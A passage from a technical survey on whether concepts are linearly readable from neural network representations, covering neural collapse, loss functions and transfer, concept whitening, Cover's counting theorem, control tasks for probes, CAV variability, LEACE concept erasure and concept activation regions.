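The probe classified more than 93% of the test images correctly, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. Since the clusters have no names, Yang and colleagues tried every way of matching them to the original classes and reported the best result. The probe is important evidence for linear readability because it used the representations themselves and worked on new images. A t-SNE picture can separate groups that no hyperplane separates in the original representations.

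The result is compatible with near collapse because $m$ measures within-class spread relative to the distances between classes, and a hyperplane can separate two groups however small they are. Suppose the merged classes are 1 apart, while the aeroplanes and dogs within one of them are 0.01 apart, with each group spread over 0.001. That class is tiny compared with the distances between classes, but a hyperplane can still separate its aeroplanes from its dogs, which would be impossible if the class had collapsed exactly to a point.

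Early in training, images of the same original class were already close together, while the two original classes in each merged class were still far apart. These classes later moved closer together, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the distances still distinguished them, and a t-SNE plot of one merged class still showed two groups. Yang and colleagues did not use a probe for this result, so it doesn't measure how accurately a hyperplane would have separated the groups.

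They also tried the opposite change, randomly splitting each of the ten classes in two to give 20 labels. At the end of training, the two halves of each class were still closer to each other than to other classes, although the labels treated them as unrelated. The arrangement of the images therefore influenced the representation both when the labels were too coarse and when they were arbitrarily fine.

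#### When the merged classes look alike

CIFAR-100's official groups are a harder test than aeroplanes and dogs, because each group contains five related classes. A ResNet-18 trained on these groups mixed bicycles with motorcycles, but separated both from buses, pickup trucks and trains. It also mixed crabs with lobsters. When Yang and colleagues merged the 100 classes at random instead, the network kept the original classes much further apart.

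Like ResNet, DenseNet preserved the original CIFAR-10 classes, but VGG did not visibly separate them at any stage. The 93% result therefore shows that a network can preserve large visible differences within a class, but it is much weaker evidence that a network can preserve subtle ones.

#### Eight classes for all of ImageNet

In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) merged classes on a much larger scale. They divided the ImageNet photographs into between 2 and 64 groups, using the main directions of variation in another network's representations, and trained networks from scratch on these groups. They compared the networks with human judgments about which of 1,854 kinds of object are most alike.

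Mehta and Bonner found that a network trained on only eight groups matched the human judgments better than one trained on the usual 1,000 classes. Its representations had distinct regions for broad categories such as animals, food and vehicles, although it wasn't given those labels. The eight groups came from a network that already represented such distinctions, so the groups may have conveyed some of them indirectly. But eight groups also had an advantage over 1,000 classes when Mehta and Bonner defined them by hand, based on whether an object is natural, how large it is and whether it belongs indoors.

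This comparison concerns distances between representations, so it doesn't show that a hyperplane separates animals from everything else. It also provides little evidence about fine distinctions. Mehta and Bonner note that recognising many specific categories requires more learning than a few broad labels provide.

### Losses that pull classes together

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, kept the labels fixed and changed the loss. They trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each of nine objectives. One was ordinary softmax cross-entropy. Others added a penalty or used label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the other classes. Some replaced cross-entropy, for example with squared error.

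They measured class separation with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar{d}_{\text{within}}}{\bar{d}_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $\bar{d}_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between two images of the same class, and $\bar{d}_{\text{total}}$ is the average distance between any two images, where distance is one minus the cosine similarity of their representations. The result is 0 if images of the same class are as far apart as images in general, and 1 if the representations of all images in each class point in the same direction.

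They then froze the networks and trained linear probes on eight other image datasets. The table gives the results for Cars, whose classes are car models, and Pets, whose classes are cat and dog breeds.

| Training objective | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 60.3% | 92.0% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 54.8% | 92.9% |
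| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9% | 0.427 | 56.1% | 92.5% |
| Dropout | 77.5% | 0.461 | 54.7% | 92.6% |
| Logit normalisation | 77.8% | 0.517 | 45.4% | 92.0% |
| Extra penalty on final weights | 77.7% | 0.572 | 50.3% | 92.4% |
| Logit penalty | 77.7% | 0.601 | 48.3% | 92.3% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 36.7% | 91.1% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 15.3% | 84.7% |

Ordinary cross-entropy had the lowest accuracy on ImageNet, but its representations worked best on most of the other datasets. Average probe accuracy across the eight datasets was about 76% for cross-entropy and 48% for squared error. The rank correlation between class separation and average probe accuracy was $-0.93$, where $-1$ means exactly reversed rankings.

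#### Changing only the temperature

The nine objectives differ in more than class separation, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied a single number within one of them. Cosine softmax computes its logits from the angle between a representation and a class's weight vector:

$$z_k = \frac{\cos(w_k, h)}{\tau} + b_k$$

When the temperature $\tau$ is 0.01, a difference of 0.1 between two cosines becomes a difference of 10 between the logits, which is enough for a very confident prediction. At 0.08, the same difference becomes only 1.25. A higher temperature therefore requires larger differences in angle for the same confidence, which led the networks to form tighter classes.

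| Temperature | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9% | 0.236 | 62.9% | 91.7% |
| 0.02 | 77.0% | 0.358 | 58.5% | 92.2% |
| 0.03 | 77.5% | 0.475 | 51.8% | 92.3% |
| 0.04 | 77.6% | 0.562 | 45.1% | 91.7% |
| 0.05 | 77.6% | 0.634 | 38.6% | 91.0% |
| 0.06 | 77.5% | 0.693 | 33.3% | 91.0% |
| 0.07 | 77.5% | 0.738 | 29.1% | 90.2% |
| 0.08 | 77.6% | 0.770 | 25.7% | 89.3% |

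Between temperatures of 0.03 and 0.08, accuracy on ImageNet barely changes, but accuracy on Cars falls by half. Networks can therefore classify their training classes equally well and still differ greatly in what else a linear probe can read from them.

Accuracy on Pets fell only from 91.7% to 89.3% across the range. Kornblith and colleagues explain this by overlap with the training labels, since 25 of the 37 breeds correspond directly to ImageNet classes. Translating an ImageNet classifier's predictions into breeds gives 71.2% accuracy without any new training. ImageNet has only broad labels for cars, such as "sports car" and "minivan", so identifying the exact model mostly requires telling apart cars within the same ImageNet class.

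Tighter classes helped when the probe had to relearn the ImageNet classes themselves from 40,000 images. Kornblith and colleagues describe representations with tighter classes as overfitted to the training classes rather than to the training images.

These probes predicted new classes of object, not attributes such as "red" or "facing left". The experiments are therefore indirect evidence about single concepts, because identifying a car model depends on many visible details, and a probe might still detect one of them after it can no longer identify the model. The accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which can draw curved boundaries, also fell on Cars, from 28.9% with ordinary cross-entropy to 9.1% with squared error. There was thus no sign that the missing information was still present in a nonlinear form.

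#### Effects in the last layers

Kornblith and colleagues compared the layers of networks trained with different losses and found consistent differences only in the last third of the network. When they retrained the whole network on each new dataset, instead of training only a probe, average accuracy was between 85.1% and 86.4% for all nine objectives. A researcher who fails to find a within-class concept at the penultimate layer may therefore still find it earlier in the network, as in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments.

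### Controlling collapse to improve transfer

Later work has tried to limit collapse deliberately. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, split a classifier into an encoder, which should keep varied information, and a projector after it, which should collapse the classes. They fixed the projector's weights in a simplex arrangement. To keep the encoder from collapsing, they added a term to the loss that pushes each representation away from its nearest neighbour in the batch:

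$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \min_{i \neq n} \lVert \bar{h}_n - \bar{h}_i \rVert$$

Here $N$ is the number of images in the batch, and $\bar{h}_n$ is the encoder's representation of image $n$, scaled to length 1. If two images have almost the same representation, the logarithm is a large negative number and the penalty is high.

They trained three kinds of network on 100 ImageNet classes and probed them on eight datasets with other classes. In a VGG17, $m$ was 2.18 in the encoder and 0.39 in the projector. Probes averaged 41.9% error on the encoder and 66.4% on the projector. A ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer showed the same pattern. But this compares different layers, and later layers tend to transfer worse anyway.

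Compared with ordinary training, the method reduced the VGG17's error on new classes from 49.5% to 41.9% and the ResNet-18's from 49.4% to 47.7%, but made almost no difference to the transformer's. Part of the VGG17 improvement seems to depend on how the network rescales its activations. Harun and colleagues had replaced batch normalisation, which uses statistics from the whole batch, with group normalisation, which treats each image separately. When their method was used with batch normalisation, the error was 52.0% and the encoder was more collapsed.

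They also compared squared error with cross-entropy again. The error rate on new classes was 17.7 percentage points higher with squared error, which agrees with the 2020 result.

*When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Li and colleagues, who found that limiting within-class collapse during pretraining improved transfer, but only up to a point. The 2026 paper applies the idea after pretraining. It freezes the original network, trains a separate stage on top, and uses the ratio of within-class to between-class spread to decide when to stop training. An engineer can therefore choose the degree of collapse without retraining the whole network.

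### Adding concept examples to training

All the experiments so far leave the concept out of training. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, included it. They doubted that ordinary training makes concepts linearly separable, and designed a module that gives each chosen concept its own axis. The module replaces a batch normalisation layer and transforms a representation $h$ into

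$$h' = Q^{\top} W (h - \mu)$$

The average representation is $\mu$. The matrix $W$ whitens the representations by giving each coordinate a variance of 1 and removing the correlations between coordinates. The matrix $Q$ then rotates the result. Every 20 batches, training adjusts $Q$ so that example images of each concept score as high as possible on that concept's axis. Training continues to update the other weights using only the class labels.

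Chen and colleagues added the module to networks that classify photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms and airfields. The concepts were objects, such as "bed", "person" and "airplane", and their examples were cropped from another dataset. A bedroom photograph may or may not include a person, so "person" is a within-class concept. The networks needed only one further pass through the training data, and scene accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in all four network designs they tested.

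One measure of how distinct concepts are is the average cosine similarity between images of different concepts, divided by the average between images of the same concept. A lower ratio means the concepts are more distinct. For seven concepts in a ResNet-18, the average ratio was 0.94 in the ordinary network, 0.85 in a network with an additional loss for classifying the concepts, and 0.35 with concept whitening.

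These ratios do not measure linear separability. Suppose pictures of beds are at $(10, 1)$ and pictures of airplanes at $(10, -1)$. The cosine between them is 0.98, so they seem almost identical, but the horizontal axis separates them perfectly. If we subtract their average, $(10, 0)$, the cosine becomes $-1$ and the horizontal axis still separates them. More generally, whitening and rotation are invertible linear transformations if the representations vary in every direction, so any hyperplane that separates two concepts after the transformation corresponds to one that separates them before it. The module can make a concept's direction more distinct, but only a change in the network's other weights can make an inseparable concept separable.

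Ranking test images by their position on each concept's axis gives more direct evidence. Across 14 concepts, images with the concept generally ranked higher on the module's axes than along CAVs from an ordinary network. But the comparison may favour the module, because Chen and colleagues trained the CAVs to separate each concept from random scene photographs and then tested them against cropped pictures of 79 other objects.

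Training on concept examples also can't make an early layer represent a concept it can't compute. When Chen and colleagues put the module at the second layer, the images that scored highest for "airplane" mostly showed white or grey objects on a blue background. At the sixteenth layer, they showed airplanes. Supplying labels for a concept can therefore produce an axis that tracks something merely associated with the concept.

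### Why training weakens some within-class concepts

These experiments suggest that within-class concepts are best preserved when they are easy to read from the network before training or when they distinguish images that look very different. A network can classify well without preserving them. Aeroplanes and dogs stayed separable under a shared label, but bicycles and motorcycles became mixed, and car models became much harder to identify as the representations within each class clustered more tightly.

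The direction of the tightening also matters. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) distinguishes between spread along the directions that separate classes and spread in all other directions. Networks trained without labels reduce the first kind but keep much of the second, so they can separate classes well and still represent other distinctions. Under full neural collapse, both kinds shrink, although only the first affects the predictions. Weight decay may be one reason the second kind shrinks, since it reduces any weights that the loss does not maintain.

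Interference between features is another possible cause. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) tests this in small models that reconstruct 16 input features and have learned to suppress one of them, B, in their output. The researchers continued training the models on only the other 15 outputs. The strength with which B entered the representation fell to 0.0025 when B still appeared in the inputs, but stayed at 0.2 when they set B to zero there. Training therefore weakened B because of its effect on the other outputs, even though no term in the loss concerned B.

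This weakening reduced a linear probe's AUROC by 0.194. AUROC is the probability that a random example with the feature scores higher than a random one without it. Information about B remained in nonlinear form, whereas in Hermann and Lampinen's XOR experiment even nonlinear probes recovered little. Training on other labels can therefore make a within-class concept unreadable to a linear probe by removing the information or by leaving it only in nonlinear form.

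## What a probe's accuracy can and cannot show

Most evidence on whether concepts are linearly readable consists of probe accuracies, and both high and low accuracies can mislead. A linear probe can score well because it has few examples to fit, or because it detects something that usually accompanies the concept. It can also fail on a concept that a nonlinear classifier detects easily. Even an accurate probe for the right concept doesn't show that the network uses the concept.

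### How many labellings a hyperplane can separate

In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how many ways of labelling a set of points a hyperplane can separate. Suppose $N$ points in $d$ dimensions are in general position, which means that no hyperplane passes through more than $d$ of them. In a plane, this rules out three points on one line. Each point can be a "yes" or a "no", so there are $2^N$ labellings, and the number of linearly separable ones is

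$$L(N, d) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{N-1}{i}$$

The bracket is the number of ways to choose $i$ items from $N-1$. Cover and Efron trace the underlying geometric result to Steiner, who proved it in two and three dimensions in 1826.

We can derive the formula by adding one point at a time. A hyperplane that separates the old points puts the new point on one side or the other, so every separable labelling of the old points extends to at least one of the larger set. It extends in both ways if a separating hyperplane can pass through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Passing through a fixed point uses up one dimension, so $L(N, d-1)$ labellings have this property. Therefore

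$$L(N+1, d) = L(N, d) + L(N, d-1)$$

A line can separate all 8 labellings of three points in a plane. A fourth point adds $L(3, 1) = 6$ separable labellings, which makes 14 out of 16. If the four points are the square of animals, the two labellings that a line can't separate are the ones that put the tiger and zebra in one class and the lion and cow in the other.

If $N$ is at most $d + 1$, the sum covers every possible choice and equals $2^{N-1}$, so a hyperplane can separate every labelling. For 100 photographs in 2,048 dimensions, there are $2^{100}$ separable labellings (about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$), and only one of them matches which animals have stripes. A perfect fit to a sample of this size is therefore no evidence that the network represents stripes.

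For larger samples, the share of labellings that are separable equals the chance of getting at most $d$ heads in $N-1$ tosses of a fair coin. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a set of university notes, approximates this with a normal curve. In 2,048 dimensions, the share falls from about 99.9% at 3,900 examples to exactly half at 4,098 and about 0.1% at 4,300. A perfect fit to 10,000 examples would therefore be very unlikely to happen by chance if the points were in general position.

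More photographs may not make a perfect fit stronger evidence if those of the same class lie close together. If 10,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal form 50 tight clusters, a probe for a concept determined by class effectively has only 50 points to fit, so a perfect fit is still unsurprising.

### Probes trained without the concept

Accuracy on new pictures rules out a probe that has only fitted arbitrary labels, but the probe may still have learned something other than the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested this with the 148 ResNet-50 probes described earlier, which fitted their training examples perfectly and averaged 81% on new pictures. For a concept such as "horse", they did the following:

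1. Train a standard probe on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without.
2. Run it on more pictures without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as containing one.
3. Train a second probe to tell these false positives from ordinary pictures without horses.
4. Test both probes on 100 new pictures with horses and 100 without.

The second probe was trained without pictures of horses. Probes of this kind still averaged 74% accuracy across the 148 concepts. The mean cosine similarity between their CAVs and the standard ones was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", two concepts that often appear in similar scenes.

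Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that standard probes rely heavily on spuriously correlated features, such as pasture for horses, which help to predict a concept but aren't necessary for it. Some of the similarity between a concept's activation vector (CAV) and the false-positive CAV follows from the procedure, because every false positive had a high score on the first probe. But the pictures also suggest that the probes use spurious features. The pictures that scored highest on the standard "car" probe showed roads, vegetation and buildings as well as cars. When the team removed the part of the car CAV that it shared with the false-positive CAV, roads and vegetation became much less prominent in images generated to match the remaining vector.

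Three measures have been proposed for use alongside ordinary accuracy. Hard accuracy is the probe's accuracy on test pictures whose backgrounds have been replaced with random pictures that don't contain the concept. A linear probe's output is a sum of contributions from different positions in the image, and the segmentation score is the share of the positive contributions that fall inside the object's outline. Augmentation robustness measures how little the output changes when a picture is flipped, loses its colour, has noise added or has its background replaced.

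The table compares standard probes with two alternatives. A difference-of-means probe uses the direction from the average negative example to the average positive one. An outline probe learns to predict where the object is in the picture. The probed layer keeps a grid of image positions, so each probe can use separate weights for each position or the same weights for all of them.

| Probe | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with random backgrounds | Positive evidence inside the outline |
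|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Outline | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Standard, shared weights | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Outline, shared weights | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

With random backgrounds, the standard probes were only slightly better than guessing. Pasted backgrounds make pictures look unnatural, which may itself lower accuracy. Even so, the outline probes did best on these pictures and worst on ordinary ones, so choosing a probe by its accuracy on ordinary pictures would have ruled out the probes that depended least on the background.

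Augmentation robustness is less informative. If $v$ is the CAV, scaled to length 1, and $\Delta h$ is the change in the representation, the measure is

$$R = 1 - \text{average of } \frac{|v \cdot \Delta h|}{\lVert \Delta h \rVert}$$

Every method scored above 0.9 on every alteration. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any direction is nearly perpendicular to a given change, so even a random $v$ would score close to 1.

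The standard and outline probes became more accurate as the number of positive examples rose from 10 to 250, but the difference-of-means probes did not. If 99 of 100 horse pictures show pasture, the one exception barely changes the average, whereas a standard probe can adjust its boundary to fit that exception.

### Control tasks and untrained networks

Whether 80% is an impressive score depends on how easy the task is. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang propose a comparison for probes that label words, for example as nouns or verbs. Such a probe may memorise the usual label for each word. It can then label "walk" a verb without any information about the word's role in the sentence. Testing the probe on new sentences doesn't reveal this, because most of their words also appeared in training.

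To build a control task, a researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which the word keeps in every sentence. For example, "walk" might be labelled an adjective wherever it appears. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the same procedure with part-of-speech labels.

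Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes labelled parts of speech about as accurately as small neural networks but were more selective, meaning that they were less able to memorise arbitrary labels. They also compared probes on the second layer of ELMo, an early language model, with probes on a random representation. Accuracy was about the same on both, but selectivity was much higher on the trained layer. Judged by accuracy alone, training would seem to have contributed nothing.

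Later work questions what control tasks measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they remove ambiguity, since each word always has the same label, and may therefore be trivial. A probe that memorises every training word and guesses the most common label for new ones has an accuracy of

$$1 - (\text{share of new words}) \times (\text{error rate of the guess})$$

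If 5% of the words in the test are new and the guess is wrong 80% of the time, the probe scores 96%.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the idea that control accuracy depends only on the probe. Control accuracy dropped substantially on a language model with random weights for all three probing methods tested. Hewitt and Liang's ELMo result implies the opposite, with higher control accuracy on the random representation. Both results show that selectivity depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. By this measure, a probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule scores worse than a simple one with the same final accuracy.

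The same kind of control would suit class-determined concepts. For "striped" in Animals with Attributes, a researcher could count the striped animals among the 50, pick the same number of animals at random, and label all their photographs "yes". If a probe learns the random group as easily as the striped one, its accuracy on "striped" reflects well-separated classes rather than anything about stripes. Under complete neural collapse, the two scores would be equal, because the gap between a group of classes and the rest depends only on how many classes are in the group.

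Within-class concepts also need an untrained network for comparison, as Hermann and Lampinen's experiments with colour showed.

### Variation between runs

Two analysts who study the same concept in the same network can get different CAVs if they draw different random negatives. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) prove that, for a logistic-regression probe with a fixed set of positives, the variance of the CAV shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ as the number $N$ of negatives grows, under mild conditions. Experimental results on images, income records and film reviews were broadly consistent with this, although for one image network the variance rose until there were about 200 negatives and then began to fall.

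The variance of the TCAV score often did not shrink in the same way, because a tiny change in the CAV can flip the sign of a sensitivity near zero. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend dividing the negatives among several runs and averaging the TCAV scores. For a stable CAV, they recommend using more negatives in each run.

Schnoor and colleagues show that splitting the sample also has a drawback. Suppose that, for one photograph, the true sensitivity is two standard errors above zero when the CAV uses all the examples. A single CAV then gives the correct sign 98% of the time. If we divide the examples among four CAVs, the sensitivity is one standard error above zero for each, and each gives the correct sign 84% of the time. The average score falls from 0.98 to 0.84, and its variance rises from 0.022 to 0.033. Splitting does help for a concept with no influence, where it cuts the variance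 from 0.25 to 0.06.

Their alternative keeps one CAV and replaces each yes-or-no vote with a probability. A sensitivity two standard errors above zero counts as 0.98, and a sensitivity of zero counts as 0.5. In tests on ten attributes and ten species from CUB, this hardly changed the ranking of concepts.

The method for fitting the CAV can matter more than the number of examples. Aslam and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a celebrity photo dataset, and tested the influence of neckties on the "not blond" class with 30 CAVs per layer. In a late layer of Inception-v3, CAVs from support vector machines, which place the boundary using the examples closest to it, gave an average TCAV score of 0.533 with a standard deviation of 0.507, which is what 16 scores of 1 and 14 scores of 0 would produce. Although the probes were more than 75% accurate, neckties seemed to matter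 in about half the runs. With difference-of-means CAVs, the score was 1 in every run.

Difference-of-means CAVs also varied less in most of the other tests, but a stable direction may still be wrong. In Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' comparison, these probes were the least accurate on random backgrounds.

Schnoor and colleagues found a related problem in CUB. For each attribute, they calculated one direction from all birds with and without it, and another by averaging the differences between those two groups within each species. The two directions could give considerably different TCAV scores. Some species have an attribute more often than others, so the direction calculated from all birds partly reflects species. More photographs would make that direction more stable but would not remove the influence of species.

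### Concepts that linear probes miss

Concept erasure shows how much a linear probe can miss, because an engineer can remove everything a linear probe could use and then check what a nonlinear one still finds. *LEACE* (2023) does this with a single formula. Its central theorem is the rule used earlier for the square of animals, that linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the groups with and without the concept have the same average representation. LEACE makes these averages equal while changing the representations as little as possible:

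$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W (h - \mu)$$

$\mu$ is the average representation. The matrix $W$ whitens the representations, as in concept whitening, and $P$ picks out the direction in which the whitened representations correlate with the concept. $W^{+}$ reverses the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result. For a yes-or-no concept, this moves each representation parallel to the line through the two group averages until the best least-squares probe gives every example the same score.

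For example, suppose two striped animals are at $(2, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$ and two plain ones at $(0, 1)$ and $(-2, -1)$. The striped animals average $(1, 0)$ and the plain ones $(-1, 0)$. The best linear score is $h_1 - h_2$, which is 1 for striped animals and $-1$ for plain ones. LEACE replaces $h_1$ with $h_2$, which puts one striped and one plain animal at $(1, 1)$ and the other two at $(-1, -1)$. Setting $h_1$ to zero would make the two class averages equal too, but the average squared change would be 2 instead of 1.

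In this example, no information about stripes remains. But in the square of animals, the averages are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing and the product $h_1 h_2$ still identifies the striped animals.

He and colleagues measured how much information about a facial attribute survives erasure in practice. They took representations of CelebA faces from four image networks (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and a masked autoencoder), erased one attribute at a time with LEACE, and trained new probes to recover it. They tested these probes on people who were not in the training data. The results are AUROC scores averaged over 85 pairs of attributes, where 0.5 is chance.

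| Probe after erasure | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear, on the data used for the erasure | 0.5 |
| Linear, on new people | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network, on new people | 0.863–0.903 |

LEACE guarantees the 0.5 score on its own fitting data, so that score can't show whether the erasure works on new photographs. Linear probes score slightly higher on new people because of errors in estimating the averages from a limited sample. The neural network's scores show that most of the usable information about the attributes remained in a form that a linear probe could barely detect.

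This is an extreme case, because the researchers altered the representations specifically to make linear probes fail. It shows how much information in a representation a linear probe can miss, but not how often ordinary training produces representations like these.

A successful nonlinear probe can mislead too, because the probe may be computing the concept rather than reading it from the network. A large enough neural network trained on raw pixels could learn to detect stripes, but this would show only that the pixels contain enough information to detect them. Nonlinear probes therefore need control tasks and untrained networks for comparison at least as much as linear ones do.

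### Readable and used

A linear probe may detect a concept that the network doesn't use, such as one stored only in the dimensions that ResNet-50's final layer ignores. It may also miss a concept that affects the output. In the square of animals, a linear probe can't detect stripes, but changing the sign of $h_1$ turns the striped tiger into a plain cow and changes the prediction.

According to *LEACE*, a network uses a concept only if its output carries information about that concept. This condition is not sufficient. Any accurate classifier meets it for class-determined concepts, whether or not it uses them. For example, a network that recognises zebras by their manes doesn't need to detect stripes, but we can still infer from its prediction of "zebra" that the animal has them.

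TCAV comes closer to testing whether a network uses a concept, but it depends on the CAV pointing in the right direction. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues calculated TCAV scores for "dog" across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A step in the "dog" direction raised the predictions for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes, so the CAV captured at least part of the concept. In several late layers, however, the scores for dog breeds did not stand out from those for other classes, which they attribute to badly aligned CAVs rather than to poor linear separability.

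A consistent score can have the same weakness. In the hair-colour example, about 99% of blond people in the photographs wore no necktie, so the network could have learned to treat neckties as evidence against blond hair. But most people who wear neckties are men, so the "necktie" CAV may also point towards "man". A score of 1 can't show whether the network responds to neckties or to men.

Researchers can also erase a concept and see whether the network still performs its task. *LEACE* erases part-of-speech information at every layer of a language model, a procedure called concept scrubbing, to measure how much the model relies on it. But erasing one concept can damage related ones.

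A chest X-ray experiment by He and colleagues shows how large this damage can be. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After the team erased "chest tube" from the representations, the AUROC of a newly trained linear probe for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731. The AUROC of a small neural network trained for the same diagnosis fell only from 0.918 to 0.897, so the linear probe's drop does not show that the diagnosis had depended mainly on tubes. Even on images with no tube, the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.886 to 0.808.

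LEACE causes this damage because it makes every linear score have the same average with and without a tube, but an accurate score for collapsed lungs should be higher on average when a tube is present. For this reason, He and colleagues also removed the difference between images with and without a tube separately within each diagnosis. The AUROC of the linear probe for collapsed lungs then fell only to 0.865, so most of the original drop came from erasing the association between tubes and collapsed lungs.

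## Linear and curved probes on image models

If a network arranges striped and plain animals like the square, a curved probe can detect stripes but a linear one can't. Researchers can look for such concepts by training both kinds of probe on the same representations. Curved probes were clearly more accurate than linear ones in small networks that classify digits and heartbeats, but the two kinds were almost equally accurate in three large pretrained image models. Layer width and the way the linear probes were trained probably explain much of this discrepancy, though a difference between two bird classifiers remains unexplained.

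### Concept activation regions

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace linear separability with a weaker requirement, which they call concept smoothness. The representation space must divide into a region where the concept is mostly present, called the concept activation region (CAR), and a region where it is mostly absent. Close neighbours in densely populated parts of the space must also fall in the same region. A CAR can be one side of a hyperplane, but it can also be a less simple shape, such as two opposite quadrants.

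To find the region, they need a measure of closeness, or kernel. They mostly use the Gaussian kernel:

$$\kappa(h, h') = e^{-\gamma^2 \lVert h - h' \rVert^2}$$

This is 1 when the two representations are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by $\gamma$. It is a radial kernel, which means that it depends only on the distance between the two points. The concept density at a point $h$ is its average closeness to $N$ positive examples minus its average closeness to $N$ negative ones:

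$$\rho(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(h, h_n^{+}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(h, h_n^{-})$$

In the square of animals with $\gamma = 1$, the density of stripes is about 0.48 at the tiger and the zebra, $-0.48$ at the lion and the cow, and 0 at the centre. The sign of the density classifies all four animals correctly, which no line can do. If we use the dot product $h \cdot h'$ as the kernel instead, the density becomes a linear score along the difference between the two group averages. These averages coincide in the square, so the score is zero everywhere.

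Calculating the density means comparing each new point with every example. For classification, Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore use a support vector classifier, which gives each example a weight $\alpha$ and sets many of the weights to zero. It places $h$ in the CAR if

$$\sum_n \alpha_n^{+} \kappa(h, h_n^{+}) - \sum_n \alpha_n^{-} \kappa(h, h_n^{-}) + \beta > 0$$

When $\gamma$ is very large, the classifier draws a separate boundary around each example and memorises the sample. A very small $\gamma$ can make the boundary almost flat across the data, so a well-tuned curved probe can approximate a linear one. If the two probes perform equally well, that suggests curvature adds little.

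Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that CAR explanations with a radial kernel stay the same when all the representations are rotated or shifted, because the distances between them don't change. Stretching a single coordinate changes those distances, so it can alter the concept region even if the final layer compensates and every prediction stays the same. CARs therefore share some of the dependence on coordinate scale that affects TCAV scores.

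The normal vector of a curved boundary varies along the boundary, but the gradient of the density gives a local CAV at each point. In the square, the local CAV at $(0.5, 0.5)$ points towards the tiger, while the one at $(-0.5, -0.5)$ points the opposite way, towards the zebra. The direction of "more striped" therefore depends on the starting point.

### Digits, heartbeats and birds

Crabbé and van der Schaar compared linear and curved probes on three networks:

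- A small convolutional network names the handwritten digits of MNIST. The concepts are "loop", "vertical line", "horizontal line" and "curvature". Each digit either has a concept or lacks it, so all four are class-determined. The digits with a loop, for example, are 0, 2, 6, 8 and 9.
- Another small convolutional network labels heartbeats in electrocardiogram (ECG) recordings as normal or abnormal. The concepts are four categories of abnormal beat, which makes them within-class concepts.
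- An Inception-v3 network, pretrained and then fine-tuned, names the 200 species in CUB. The concepts are 112 attributes such as wing colour, with the species-level labels described earlier, so they are class-determined.

For each concept and layer, they drew 200 positive and 200 negative examples from the network's training set. They fitted a linear probe and a Gaussian support vector classifier to these, and tested both on a balanced set of 100 examples from the test set. For the digits and heartbeats, they repeated this ten times with new samples.

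The curved probes were substantially more accurate overall. Their accuracy tended to rise with depth, and their lead over the linear probes was largest in the last layers. At Inception-v3's penultimate layer, the curved probes averaged 93%. In two earlier layers, some bird probes failed a permutation test, which checks whether a probe does better than probes trained on shuffled labels.

Crabbé and van der Schaar explain the pattern with Cover's theorem. Linear separation is easier in the early layers, which have more dimensions, and often fails once the number of dimensions is comparable to the number of examples. They conclude that a network can encode a concept well even where accurate linear separation is impossible.

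### Curved concepts or too few examples

This explanation can be checked against the width of each network's penultimate layer, which is 5 units in the digit network, 32 in the heartbeat network and 2,048 in the bird network.

The digit network squeezes ten classes into five dimensions, so by Radon's theorem some class-determined concept must be linearly inseparable. By Cover's count, even if each digit shrank to a point, at most 381 of the 511 ways to divide the ten digits into two groups could be linearly separable. A linear probe on this layer fits only six parameters to 400 examples, so its errors probably come from how the network arranged the digits rather than from a shortage of examples. But this network is unusual, since most image classifiers have more dimensions than classes.

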